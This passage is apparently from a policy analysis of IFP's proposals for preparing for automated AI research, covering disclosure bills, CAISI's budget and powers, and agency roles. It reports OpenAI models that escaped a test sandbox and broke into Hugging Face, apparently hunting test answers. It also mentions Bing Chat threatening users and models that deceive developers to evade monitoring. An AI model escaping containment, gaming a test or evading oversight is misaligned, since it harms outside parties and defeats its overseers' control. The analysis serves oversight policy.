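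The fourth criterion is against disadvantaging cautious companies and countries, which voluntary measures often do because less careful companies can ignore them. The simplest remedy is a binding rule for everyone, but somebody has to enforce it, and the fifth criterion is against creating a regulator that is likely to be misused. IFP's compromise is to make companies disclose how they manage risks, while leaving most disclosure about their research voluntary, and to expand CAISI instead of founding a new agency. This reduces the conflict between the two criteria but doesn't remove it, because a government could misuse new powers just as easily if it gave them to an existing agency. The fifth criterion doesn't cover that case, since it applies only to a "new regulatory apparatus".

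Caution can do harm even when everyone has good information. Clark summarizes *Racing to Ruin*, in which researchers at MIT and Columbia model two firms developing a technology that could cause a disaster and permanently wipe out both firms' profits. Each firm would prefer to stop second, after confirming that its rival has stopped. When the firms trust each other only moderately, more transparency can at first make an early stop less likely, because each firm loses less by waiting for confirmation. Early stopping becomes stable again only when each firm can detect the other's behavior quickly enough.

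The two-firm model shows that a policy can be cheap, pass the third criterion and still make the dangerous world worse, but it can't show how large this effect would be among real AI companies. A test that covered both worlds would at least prompt policymakers to check for such harm.

IFP also presents the criteria as a test for each policy separately, although a policy's value can depend on the others. Thresholds for dangerous research, for example, depend on disclosure. Congress might pass the popular measures, such as help with electricity, and drop the ones that would make it possible to slow down. Each measure it passed could still meet the low-regret criteria, but together they might accelerate AI without making it safer.

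### Related proposals

Winter and Bullock (2026), who work at a research group called the Institute for Law & AI, had already looked for policies that suit several possible futures. In *Radical Optionality*, published three months before IFP's recommendations, they argued that some policies reduce risk without meaningfully affecting innovation. They want governments to avoid overregulating in the short term while building the ability to regulate well later. Bullock (2026) places this approach between "permissionless innovation", in which the government mostly enforces existing laws and helps industry regulate itself, and the precautionary principle, under which developers would have to prove that their systems are safe.

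Their list, which includes reporting requirements, whistleblower protection, government testing of models and better security for model weights, overlaps heavily with IFP's. But Winter and Bullock are much less worried about public spending. They expect their measures to place a negligible burden on companies and to cost mainly taxpayers' money. Given a real chance of a change as large as the Industrial Revolution, they conclude that virtually anything a government can do to improve the odds of a good outcome, even marginally, is worth the cost. This goes too far, because it would justify almost any program with a small chance of helping, and governments have limited staff, attention and money.

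They do offer an argument that IFP's criteria lack. Institutions take a long time to build, so a government that waits for certainty may not have a working one when it needs it. That is a reason to think that, in the dangerous world, preparing early would prevent much more harm than preparing late.

Dean Ball, the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, is more skeptical of regulation, although he told 80,000 Hours that the chance of superintelligence within 20 years is 80% or more. He worries that society will lock itself into a bad arrangement, because "regulation invites path dependency" and nobody yet understands what the problem will look like. His example is open-source AI, which could plausibly become a useful check on the power of AI companies. Restricting it early might remove a safeguard that people later need.

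If Ball is right, the best early measures are useful in many different futures and easy for a later government to undo. IFP's criteria cover usefulness across futures better than reversibility. They refer to irreversible harms from AI but don't require the policies themselves to be reversible. An expiry date on new powers would be a simple way to fix this.

The worked example shows roughly how much this matters. Suppose there is an even chance that, in the harmless world, officials use their new powers to impose an unnecessary slowdown. The expected loss from preparing in that world rises from 5 to 17.5, halfway to the loss of 30 from slowing down. Preparing then beats doing nothing only if the risk exceeds about 23%, compared with 8% before. So someone who distrusts the government can reasonably reject a policy that seems to have almost no downside to someone who trusts it.

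### How much evidence should come first?

Many critics of AI regulation want stronger evidence of harm before governments act. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that too high a standard can prevent the evidence from ever appearing. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for instance, fixed Bing Chat after it threatened users in 2023 but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also tend to study harms that are easy to measure, and a technology can have a good record until its first disaster. The tobacco and fossil fuel industries both used calls for more research to delay regulation.

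These historical cases are less decisive than they look. Casper and colleagues chose industries whose products really were harmful, so the cases don't show how often a demand for more evidence prevented a pointless rule. They are more convincing when they distinguish rules that produce information from rules that restrict what companies may do. It makes little sense to demand strong evidence before adopting a rule that would require companies to disclose it.

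Some of their opponents could accept this. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), by Bommasani and colleagues, sets a high standard of evidence for "highly committal" policies, which leaves room for lighter ones on weaker evidence. Both sides could agree on IFP's transparency proposals. But Casper and colleagues' argument also counts against IFP's decision to keep much of the disclosure voluntary, since companies would still choose what the public sees.

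### Reception of the package

Clark's favorable review was the most prominent endorsement. He argued that the outcome will be worse if society has fewer options for dealing with AI systems that improve themselves, but he did not check the individual recommendations against IFP's criteria. Anthropic, which he co-founded, would benefit from several of the recommendations, including more electricity, easier construction of data centers and action against rivals that copy American models. His support is some evidence that a leading AI company could accept the package, but not that the test behind it is sound.

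There has been little public criticism of the package as a whole, and the clearest objections came from readers of the two Noahpinion posts. One reader of the post by Fist and colleagues saw no chance of a sensible, well-informed Congress within ten years and doubted that the government would enforce new rules or move fast enough. Another admired the plan but thought it read like science fiction because no shock comparable to Sputnik had yet pushed Washington to act. Both objections are about whether the government would carry out the plan, which the five criteria do not test. They have some merit, since eight of the 23 recommendations need Congress to act.

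A reader of the earlier post by Fist and Khan saw a possible contradiction. IFP wants to be able to move resources away from risky frontier research, but also wants to extend the American lead, which seems to require more of that research. IFP argues that a larger lead would give American companies time to shift computing power from automated research to safety and commercial uses. This argument holds up better for some measures than for others. Export controls can widen the lead by slowing China down, without speeding up American companies. More electricity and data centers would speed up those companies directly, and nothing in the package requires them to use the extra time for safety.

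People who expect superintelligence soon are likely to find the package too weak. Another reader recommended Plan A, a proposal by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors for a verified slowdown by the United States and China. Kokotajlo discussed it on a Lawfare podcast in August. He and his co-authors think superintelligence must be delayed to keep its disruptive effects from outweighing its benefits. In the worked example's terms, they think the risk is well above 56%, or that preparation alone would prevent far too little of the damage.

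The opposite complaint is that modest preparation is a first step toward heavy regulation. This follows from Ball's worry about path dependency, although he was discussing AI regulation in general, not IFP's package. The complaint is strongest against the recommendations that would give CAISI more influence over companies and have it write thresholds for dangerous research. It is much weaker against respirator stockpiles or software patches, which give nobody new power over AI companies.

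## Disclosure by AI companies

IFP's first two recommendations would give outsiders more information about what happens inside AI companies. In the first, IFP asks the companies to voluntarily publish data on how far they have automated their research. In the second, it asks Congress to impose legal duties on them, limited to risk management, safety incidents, whistleblowers and the rules that companies train their models to follow.

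### Five kinds of information

IFP builds its list on earlier work by CSET and the Elasticity Institute.

| Kind of information | Examples | IFP's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| General capabilities and the science of AI | How internal models perform on long, messy tasks; how much each stage of training contributes to progress; how capabilities grow with added resources | Voluntary |
| Capabilities needed for AI research | Test results on debugging and chip design, on generating and ranking hypotheses, and on setting a research team's direction | Voluntary |
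| Each company's own automation | Compute spent on experiments designed by AI compared with those designed by people; how often people review each type of task; the gap between internal and public models | Voluntary |
| Risk management and incidents | The company's risk framework; what it has done to carry the framework out; incidents arising from automated research | Required |
| Model behavior specifications | The documents setting out the values and norms a model should follow, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude | Required |

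Data on each company's own automation would be the most useful for pacing. If AI designs most of a company's experiments and people review few of them, the company is close to full automation, regardless of benchmark results. The gap between internal and public models is also directly relevant to the worry that one company could gain too much power.

Researchers at GovAI, an AI governance research organization, had proposed similar measures in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026). They pay more attention than IFP to the *oversight gap*, their term for the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. They suggest that companies track how often AI makes high-stakes decisions, how often AI systems try to subvert their controls, and how many errors get past human reviewers. They also want to know whether automation speeds up safety research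 as much as it does capabilities research. No single measure is reliable, but some combinations would be alarming, such as AI making more high-stakes decisions while its work contains more defects.

Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting for several of the most sensitive measures, including how companies divide their compute, and perhaps publish only industry-wide totals. IFP generally prefers publication, so that outside experts can build their own forecasts, and would have companies report confidentially to the government only on particularly sensitive facts.

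### Why IFP would keep most of it voluntary

AI companies normally used to publish technical details. In 2020 OpenAI described GPT-3's architecture, training recipe and data in detail, and in 2022 Google published scaling laws showing how a model's capabilities depend on its size, data and training compute. IFP wants employees to press their managers to resume this practice, and wants industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum to promote it.

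IFP says legal mandates should focus on risk management but gives little explanation for that limit. One plausible reason is that nobody yet knows which measures of automation are informative, so a law could lock in bad ones. The case for reporting a loss of control doesn't depend on choosing the right measure. A broad mandate would also need an agency that could demand commercial data, which fits badly with IFP's fifth criterion.

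### The OpenAI incident and the state laws

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safeguards switched off. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes how the models escaped the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. They were apparently looking for the answers to the test, and nobody had told them to leave the test environment or attack another company.

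According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI identified its own models as the attacker five days later. Helen Toner, the executive director of CSET, and others called for far more detail, as Forlini (2026) reported in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face then published a 23-page report with contributions from OpenAI, and that OpenAI added seven bullet points to its own post.

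In its full technical report, published on 26 August, OpenAI conceded that it had missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI also let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigate. But Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, found that the investigators could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or how well it had responded. As a result, outsiders know a good deal about what the models did but much less about what OpenAI's managers knew.

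The state AI safety laws required none of this disclosure. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Developers with annual revenue of $500 million or more must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). They must also send the state confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Developers must report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The law firm O'Melveny puts the maximum penalty for large developers at $1 million per violation.

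New York's RAISE Act also requires safety disclosures and incident reports, and it creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois has gone further by requiring annual independent audits starting in 2028, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026).

IFP says that neither California's law nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose the incident. Under California's law, losing control of a model is reportable only if it kills or injures someone or causes catastrophic harm. KQED adds that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. A state official confirmed at a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". Even a reportable incident might have stayed secret, because the public can't obtain the reports through records requests (CalMatters, 2025)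 and the state's own summary reports don't begin until 2027.

It is also hard to tell whether companies obey SB 53. In February a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released a coding model. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI denied this and that the attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. The attorney general has since announced an investigation into the Hugging Face hack.

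### The three federal bills

IFP supports the disclosure provisions of three bills in Congress.

The FRONTIER Act is the broadest. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same computing threshold as SB 53 and puts heavier duties on bigger companies. A "large" developer is one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. It would have to:

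- publish a framework that explains how it sets risk thresholds, tests models against them, and decides whether to release a model or use it internally;
- hire an independent auditor each year to check that it follows the framework;
- send the Commerce Department a confidential summary of catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months.

"Catastrophic" here means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Companies could redact the published version to protect trade secrets or security, but they would have to justify the redactions and give the government the full version.

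The bill would require every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours. The definition includes theft of model weights, loss of control of a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. Unlike SB 53, the bill doesn't require that anyone be hurt for an incident to qualify.

The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Republican Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced in June, would let the Commerce Department decide which models to cover. Companies would have to report dangerous behavior and capabilities as well as actual harm. They would have seven days to report that a model had tried to evade oversight or gain unauthorized access, or that it could materially help someone make biological weapons. They would also have to report near misses in which only luck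 or an outsider had prevented harm. The reports would be confidential, and agencies could not use them to regulate or punish a company, except for breaking the reporting rules. These protections should make companies more candid.

It is the only one of the three that specifically mentions automated AI research, but the clause applies only when a model shows "when unprompted" that it can materially accelerate or automate AI research. This is a serious flaw because AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic mostly do research that people have asked them to do, so a company could hand nearly all of its research to agents without triggering the clause. IFP quotes this wording without pointing out the problem. Congress could fix it by deleting "when unprompted".

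The third bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, protects employees. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. His office's *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act* argues that restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements discourage staff from going to the government. Employees could take a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss. Anyone whose company retaliated could get their job back with double back pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. SB 53 already protects some whistleblowers in California, so the main benefit would be a national rule.

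| | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | AI Incident Reporting Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published risk framework | Yes | Yes, with an annual audit | No |
| Regular summaries of internal risk | Yes | Yes | No |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 7 days |
| Does loss of control count if nobody is hurt? | Only if the harm is catastrophic | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation per day | $2 million per violation per day |

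None of the three bills would require companies to publish their model behavior specifications, so IFP calls for new legislation. This should be the easiest part of Recommendation 2, since OpenAI and Anthropic already publish theirs. The law would need to cover internal models as well as public ones.

### What the bills would have changed in July

The FRONTIER Act would very likely have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of realizing what had happened. The bill doesn't define "loss of control", which leaves some room for dispute, but models that escape from a test and attack another company are about as clear a case as one could expect.

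The AI Incident Reporting Act would probably have required a report within seven days. It excludes behavior that appears only because an evaluation was designed to produce it. OpenAI could have cited this exclusion because it was running a hacking test, but the test was not designed to make the models escape or attack an outside company. The provision on near misses might also have applied to any greater harm that Hugging Face prevented by detecting the attack and shutting it down itself.

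Getting earlier warnings is harder, because both deadlines start only when a company knows, or has good reason to believe, that something reportable has happened. OpenAI had overlooked signs of trouble for weeks, so a reporting duty might not have produced a report until after the attack. In August, after the attack, OpenAI asked California to require developers to monitor their models for serious incidents during training and testing, as described in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Adding such a duty to the federal bills would make their deadlines much more effective.

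Neither bill's incident-reporting provisions would have required OpenAI to tell the public, or even Hugging Face. The government would have learned sooner, but the public would still have depended on the two companies for information. The whistleblower bill could have protected an employee who noticed the warning signs in May and took them to Congress, but it would not have required anyone to come forward.

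### Prospects after the midterms

None of the three bills had become law by early December 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists that bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with 11 co-sponsors from both parties. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI bill could be ready for a floor vote in December. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) shows Moran's bill in the same committee with no co-sponsors. The whistleblower bill has been in a Senate committee since May 2025, although the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* publicized a letter of support from 22 groups. Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 will lapse and need to be reintroduced.

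The November elections gave Democrats control of both chambers and made a stronger version of the FRONTIER Act more likely. Trahan outlined revisions on 19 November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. These additions would bring the bill much closer to IFP's main concern, since the original contains nothing specific to automated research. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

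The revisions would also leave stricter state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The original bill would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, independent audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law as the targets of this restriction. The change matters for Recommendation 2 because the original bill would improve on California's definition of an incident but make it harder for states to fill gaps in the federal law.

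Passing any of this will still be difficult. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, notes that a bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate and that President Trump opposes binding AI regulation. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. With 56 Democratic senators and at least 259 Democratic representatives, an override would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House, even if every Democrat voted for it.

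Wiblin sees signs that whistleblower protection and incident reporting could reach those numbers. Moran now co-chairs a bipartisan House caucus on AI safety, and Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, has proposed her own incident-reporting rules, which would cover "unsafe recursive self-improvement", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). These are good reasons to expect the narrower measures to pass before the whole FRONTIER Act does. In the meantime, the new majorities can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without the president's signature, which could reveal more about the July incident than any of the bills would have.

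### Secrecy and Chinese rivals

IFP argues that publishing industry-wide technical facts would give no company much of an advantage, because the leading American and Chinese companies already understand most of them. Facts about one company's automation are more sensitive, but IFP thinks the public interest in disclosing them outweighs the commercial harm. It accepts that companies should keep some breakthroughs secret, especially those that foreign rivals don't know about.

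Company disclosures since August partly support IFP's position. The autumn figures from OpenAI and Anthropic show rivals that automation is working without showing them how to do it. However, Anthropic withheld much of the key evidence behind METR's assessment.

IFP's exception for breakthroughs is therefore large when each company decides what the exception covers. GovAI's confidential reporting would handle this better, because a government body could see the sensitive figures and publish totals for the industry. Independent researchers would have less to work with, which seems reasonable for details such as how a company divides its compute, but not for basic figures such as how often people review AI's work.

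### The burden on smaller companies

Darren Kimura, the chief executive of the AI company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that tougher rules could give established companies a "moat" against newer competitors, because staff, technology and internal reviews cost money. OpenAI made a similar argument in 2025 while resisting state requirements. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, worries more about rules that vary between states, which he said fall hardest on small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

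Kimura was talking about OpenAI's proposal to monitor models throughout development, which would cost far more than writing reports. The FRONTIER Act's framework and audit requirements would apply only to companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development, which can afford them. Smaller frontier developers would still have to report incidents and publish a report with each new model. For most of them, this should cost little compared with training a frontier model.

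### Voluntary disclosure under competition

A company that publishes unflattering data invites criticism that less open rivals avoid. Anthropic faced such criticism after METR's assessment. KQED noted in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures, but that other companies might have had them too. Meta disclosed one soon afterward.

IFP relies on employees and industry bodies to overcome this. They may have had some influence, because OpenAI and Anthropic have published more since August than before. But OpenAI measures how often its agents succeed and Anthropic measures the share of work that Claude leads, so nobody can use these figures to tell which company is closer to full automation. The Frontier Model Forum could help by agreeing on common definitions, but a company could still decline to report figures based on them.

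Congress could take a middle course between IFP's voluntary approach and mandatory full publication by adding a few standard figures, such as the share of compute used for AI-designed experiments, to the confidential summaries that the FRONTIER Act already requires. This would take little extra work and would close the biggest gap in Recommendation 1.

### The five criteria

Recommendation 1 easily meets most of IFP's criteria. It restricts no research, doesn't slow the use of existing AI and creates no regulator. It is cheap, and the data would be useful to scientists even if automation stalled. It does badly on the fourth criterion, because voluntary disclosure puts companies that disclose more at a disadvantage. An industry-wide agreement could solve this, but only if the least willing companies joined.

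Recommendation 2 does better on that criterion because every company above the threshold would face the same duties. Its main elements concern catastrophic risks and would cost little relative to the companies' budgets. Incident reports would also be valuable even if AI research doesn't accelerate, since the Hugging Face break-in didn't depend on faster research.

The choice of bill matters for the fifth criterion. Moran's bill limits how agencies can use the reports, and the whistleblower bill gives officials no new control over AI development. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, make the largest developers hire government-licensed verifiers, and let the Commerce Secretary suspend work on a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. IFP treats these provisions as outside the scope of its recommendations, but Congress would be voting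 on them too. The emergency orders would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding, and companies could challenge them in court, which reduces the danger of misuse. Even so, someone who distrusts the government could support all of IFP's disclosure recommendations and still reasonably oppose the FRONTIER Act.

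## A stronger federal AI center and thresholds for dangerous research

Recommendations 3 to 6 concern what the federal government would do with better information about AI companies. IFP wants a larger and more influential CAISI, a clear division of work among agencies, and closer intelligence monitoring of Chinese AI. It also wants CAISI to write the risk thresholds that conditional pacing depends on. Since August, the White House has instead given the leading role to national security officials, and in November CAISI was still receiving only $10 million a year.

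### What CAISI does and how it lost influence

CAISI tests American frontier models under voluntary agreements with their developers and evaluates foreign models. In theory it also coordinates other agencies' work on AI risks. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI and told it to focus more on national security and foreign AI. In the autumn of 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after President Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

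No law defines these duties, and neither companies nor other agencies have to follow CAISI's advice. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives an example. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's latest model days before the government used export controls to take it offline, but the decision came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. (Transformer is an AI news site. Its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funded IFP under its earlier name, Open Philanthropy.)

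The center has also had trouble keeping a director. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. The acting director is Arvind Raman, who already runs the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that houses CAISI (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In June the administration also stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments.

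Like CAISI, Britain's AI Security Institute has no direct regulatory powers, but it has more than three times the staff and far more influence. OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety documents for several recent models list vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. One of the British institute's leaders also advises the prime minister on AI. This comparison supports IFP's view that a testing center needs access to senior officials as well as money.

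### Where the $84 million comes from

The figure comes from a May report on CAISI's budget (IFP, 2026) by Jonah Weinbaum and Arthur Tellis, who also worked on the August report. They listed the jobs that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan gives CAISI, estimated how many people each would need, and checked their estimates with evaluation organizations and against the British institute.

IFP assumes that each employee costs about $350,000 a year. That is a salary of $195,200, the top of the normal federal pay scale in Washington, multiplied by 1.8 to cover benefits and other running costs. With the 184 staff that IFP recommends, the sum works out roughly as follows:

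- 184 people at $350,000 each cost $64.4 million.
- Another 10% for other overhead brings this to $70.8 million.
- Outside contracts (10% of that total) and computing (8%) add $12.8 million, for a total of $83.6 million.

IFP acknowledges that a single pay rate overstates the cost of administrators and understates the cost of senior researchers. The 1.8 multiplier also reflects NIST's own operating costs, so the extra 10% may count some overhead twice. Without that 10%, the total would be about $76 million. Neither point changes the conclusion much, since CAISI's funding is a small fraction of either total.

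IFP estimated CAISI's fiscal 2026 budget at about $15 million, with $10 million from Congress and the rest from half of a $10 million loan spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026. The loan covered only those two years, so CAISI may now have less money than when IFP made its estimate.

| Budget | Dollars per year |
|---|---|
| Current funding from Congress | 10 million |
| House bill to put CAISI into law | 20 million |
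| IFP's "limited" center, with basic tests and few secondary tasks | 26 million |
| President's request for fiscal 2027 | 27–28 million |
| IFP's "equipped" center | 84 million |
| Draft Great American AI Act | 100 million |
| British institute's share of its government's budget, applied to the US | 850 million |

The president's request appears as a range because IFP gives it as $27 million, while NIST planned an increase from $11 million to $28 million. The administration prepared the request before Claude Mythos showed how quickly AI hacking ability could jump.

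### What Congress has done about the money

Both parties support strengthening CAISI. On 25 June the House Science Committee voted unanimously to advance a bill by Representative Obernolte that would write the center into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In July Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Obernolte at a hearing that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Kratsios pointed out that the experts it needs can earn much more in the private sector.

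Obernolte thinks the center will eventually need about $100 million a year. He offered an amendment for that amount but withdrew it, saying nobody yet knew exactly what CAISI required. Transformer's sources say a House rule capped the figure at $20 million. The $20 million is less than the president requested and less than IFP's estimate for even a limited center. It is also only an authorization, so Congress would still have to provide the money in an appropriations bill.

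Two other proposals cover the same ground. Obernolte and Trahan's draft Great American AI Act would authorize $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2029, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reported in June. Two Democratic and two Republican senators introduced a bill in February that would also give CAISI a legal basis and expand federal authority to hire AI experts, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. Both proposals, like the disclosure bills, will have to start again if Congress hasn't passed them by 3 January.

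### The powers IFP would add

IFP cares more about what CAISI can do than about its size. It recommends giving CAISI a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet-level official and letting it advise the whole federal government, including on export controls. IFP also wants CAISI to organize a group of outside evaluators.

The most important new power would be placing CAISI staff inside frontier AI companies, where they could see major research projects, internal deployments and how seriously managers take risk. This would address a weakness of private evaluators such as METR, which see only what a company agrees to show them, and only for as long as it invites them. But CAISI's present agreements are voluntary, so it could not demand entry. Unless Congress made access compulsory, a company with something to hide could refuse to admit the staff or keep them away from the relevant project.

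CAISI would also sign contracts with the companies to support safety work. It might subsidize computing power for teams that study alignment (making models pursue the goals their developers intend) or pay for better monitoring of models. These contracts would be one of the few concrete incentives in IFP's plan to move resources toward safety.

The $84 million wouldn't pay for much of this. Under IFP's formula, only about $7 million a year would go to all outside contracts and grants, and that money is meant to pay for specialist expertise. IFP estimated the $84 million for the Action Plan's tasks, before it proposed these extra ones. The August report calls that figure a minimum, and IFP expects that managing a response to automated AI research would need "substantially greater capacity and resources". A program large enough to influence how frontier companies use their chips would probably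 need its own budget.

### Which agency should lead

In Recommendation 4, IFP asks the White House to make the Commerce Department the government's lead on frontier AI, with CAISI as its center of expertise. Other agencies would use CAISI's tests and analysis to manage the risks they know best. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention would handle biological risks and the Treasury financial ones. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects sensitive US networks, would help companies with security and track attackers across the industry. It would also give CAISI data on how useful AI is in its own codebreaking.

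Commerce has relevant strengths, including NIST's laboratories, semiconductor experts and the office that runs export controls. But the department's mission is to promote economic growth, which could conflict with warning about a profitable product. Some members of the House Science Committee have discussed moving CAISI to the Energy, State or War Department, and the House bill calls for a study of moving CAISI out of NIST.

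The White House had already given much of the job to others. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary government access to powerful models before release. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the process has three main steps:

1. Agencies develop a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and the NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
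2. A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the model goes to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government together choose which partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, get the model early so that they can strengthen their defenses.

Under the order, these provisions can't be read as creating a mandatory license. The order requires consultation with NIST but doesn't mention CAISI. An earlier draft allowed 90 days of access, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

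This should help defenders patch software before attackers get a new model, but it does little about automated AI research. A model that was extremely good at research but mediocre at hacking would not be covered. The 30 days are also counted back from the outside release, so a company could use a model internally for months before the government saw it.

The framework's details are hard to judge because it was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In August, a White House official had confirmed that the administration had finished the framework but would not describe it, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Transformer had heard that CAISI would play a "crucial" role. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026),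 which proposes ways to strengthen the order, objects to accepting high-stakes AI on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence".

In October Trump moved further from IFP's design. He put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal AI policy, as Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported. The force answers directly to Trump and his chief of staff. Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* names other members from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office, but none from Commerce. The force has 120 days, until early February 2027, to report on the risks of AI and the government's role.

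The new arrangement gives someone clear responsibility, which is part of what IFP wanted. An intelligence chief can also bring together classified information that Commerce might struggle to get. The disadvantage is secrecy. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter pushes consumer protection, privacy and civil rights into the background.

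### Intelligence on Chinese AI

In Recommendation 5, IFP asks the NSA, CIA and FBI to gather more intelligence on Chinese AI companies, their leading researchers and the officials who regulate them. It wants the agencies to do this through one shared organization and give analysts access to all raw intercepts and reports from human sources. The analysts would warn leaders if Chinese AI was about to pose a serious danger, if companies were evading chip controls, or if China was breaking a commitment to manage risks.

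The same agencies would help American AI companies catch spies, including AI agents that try to steal research. All of this would begin with a classified presidential memorandum, so outsiders can't tell whether the government has already acted. The case for this intelligence work is strong, because a decision to slow American research would depend on knowing what Chinese companies were doing. Wide access to raw intelligence would make analysis faster but would also let one disloyal analyst leak much more.

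### Guidelines for rapid AI progress

Under Recommendation 6, CAISI would write guidelines for managing a sudden acceleration in AI capabilities. It would take public input from leading American developers, foreign AI companies, chipmakers such as Nvidia, and outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research. IFP wants the guidelines to include:

- thresholds for unacceptable risk from AI systems that do AI research;
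- *if-then commitments*, under which reaching a certain capability or level of risk triggers a safeguard or a decision about release;
- how much human oversight automated research needs, and how much oversight is needed for models that keep learning while in use;
- preferred methods for alignment, security and monitoring of AI agents;
- how to divide resources between making models more capable and making them safer, and which lines of research carry less risk;
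- a plan for moving researchers and computing power without ruining the companies.

A hypothetical if-then commitment is that if AI systems can plan and run a training project without help, then a person must approve every training run above a set size. As with conditional pacing in general, people who doubt that AI systems will gain this ability give up little by agreeing.

Recommendation 6 is softer than IFP's general description of pacing. In the report's introduction, crossing a threshold leads to incentives for moving resources, but under the recommendation it would only trigger "consideration" of such a move. IFP isn't asking the government or the companies to commit to any particular guidelines, and it thinks their main value is in the planning itself. That makes the guidelines easier to accept but much less likely to change what a company does when a slowdown would cost it money.

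### IFP's illustrative thresholds

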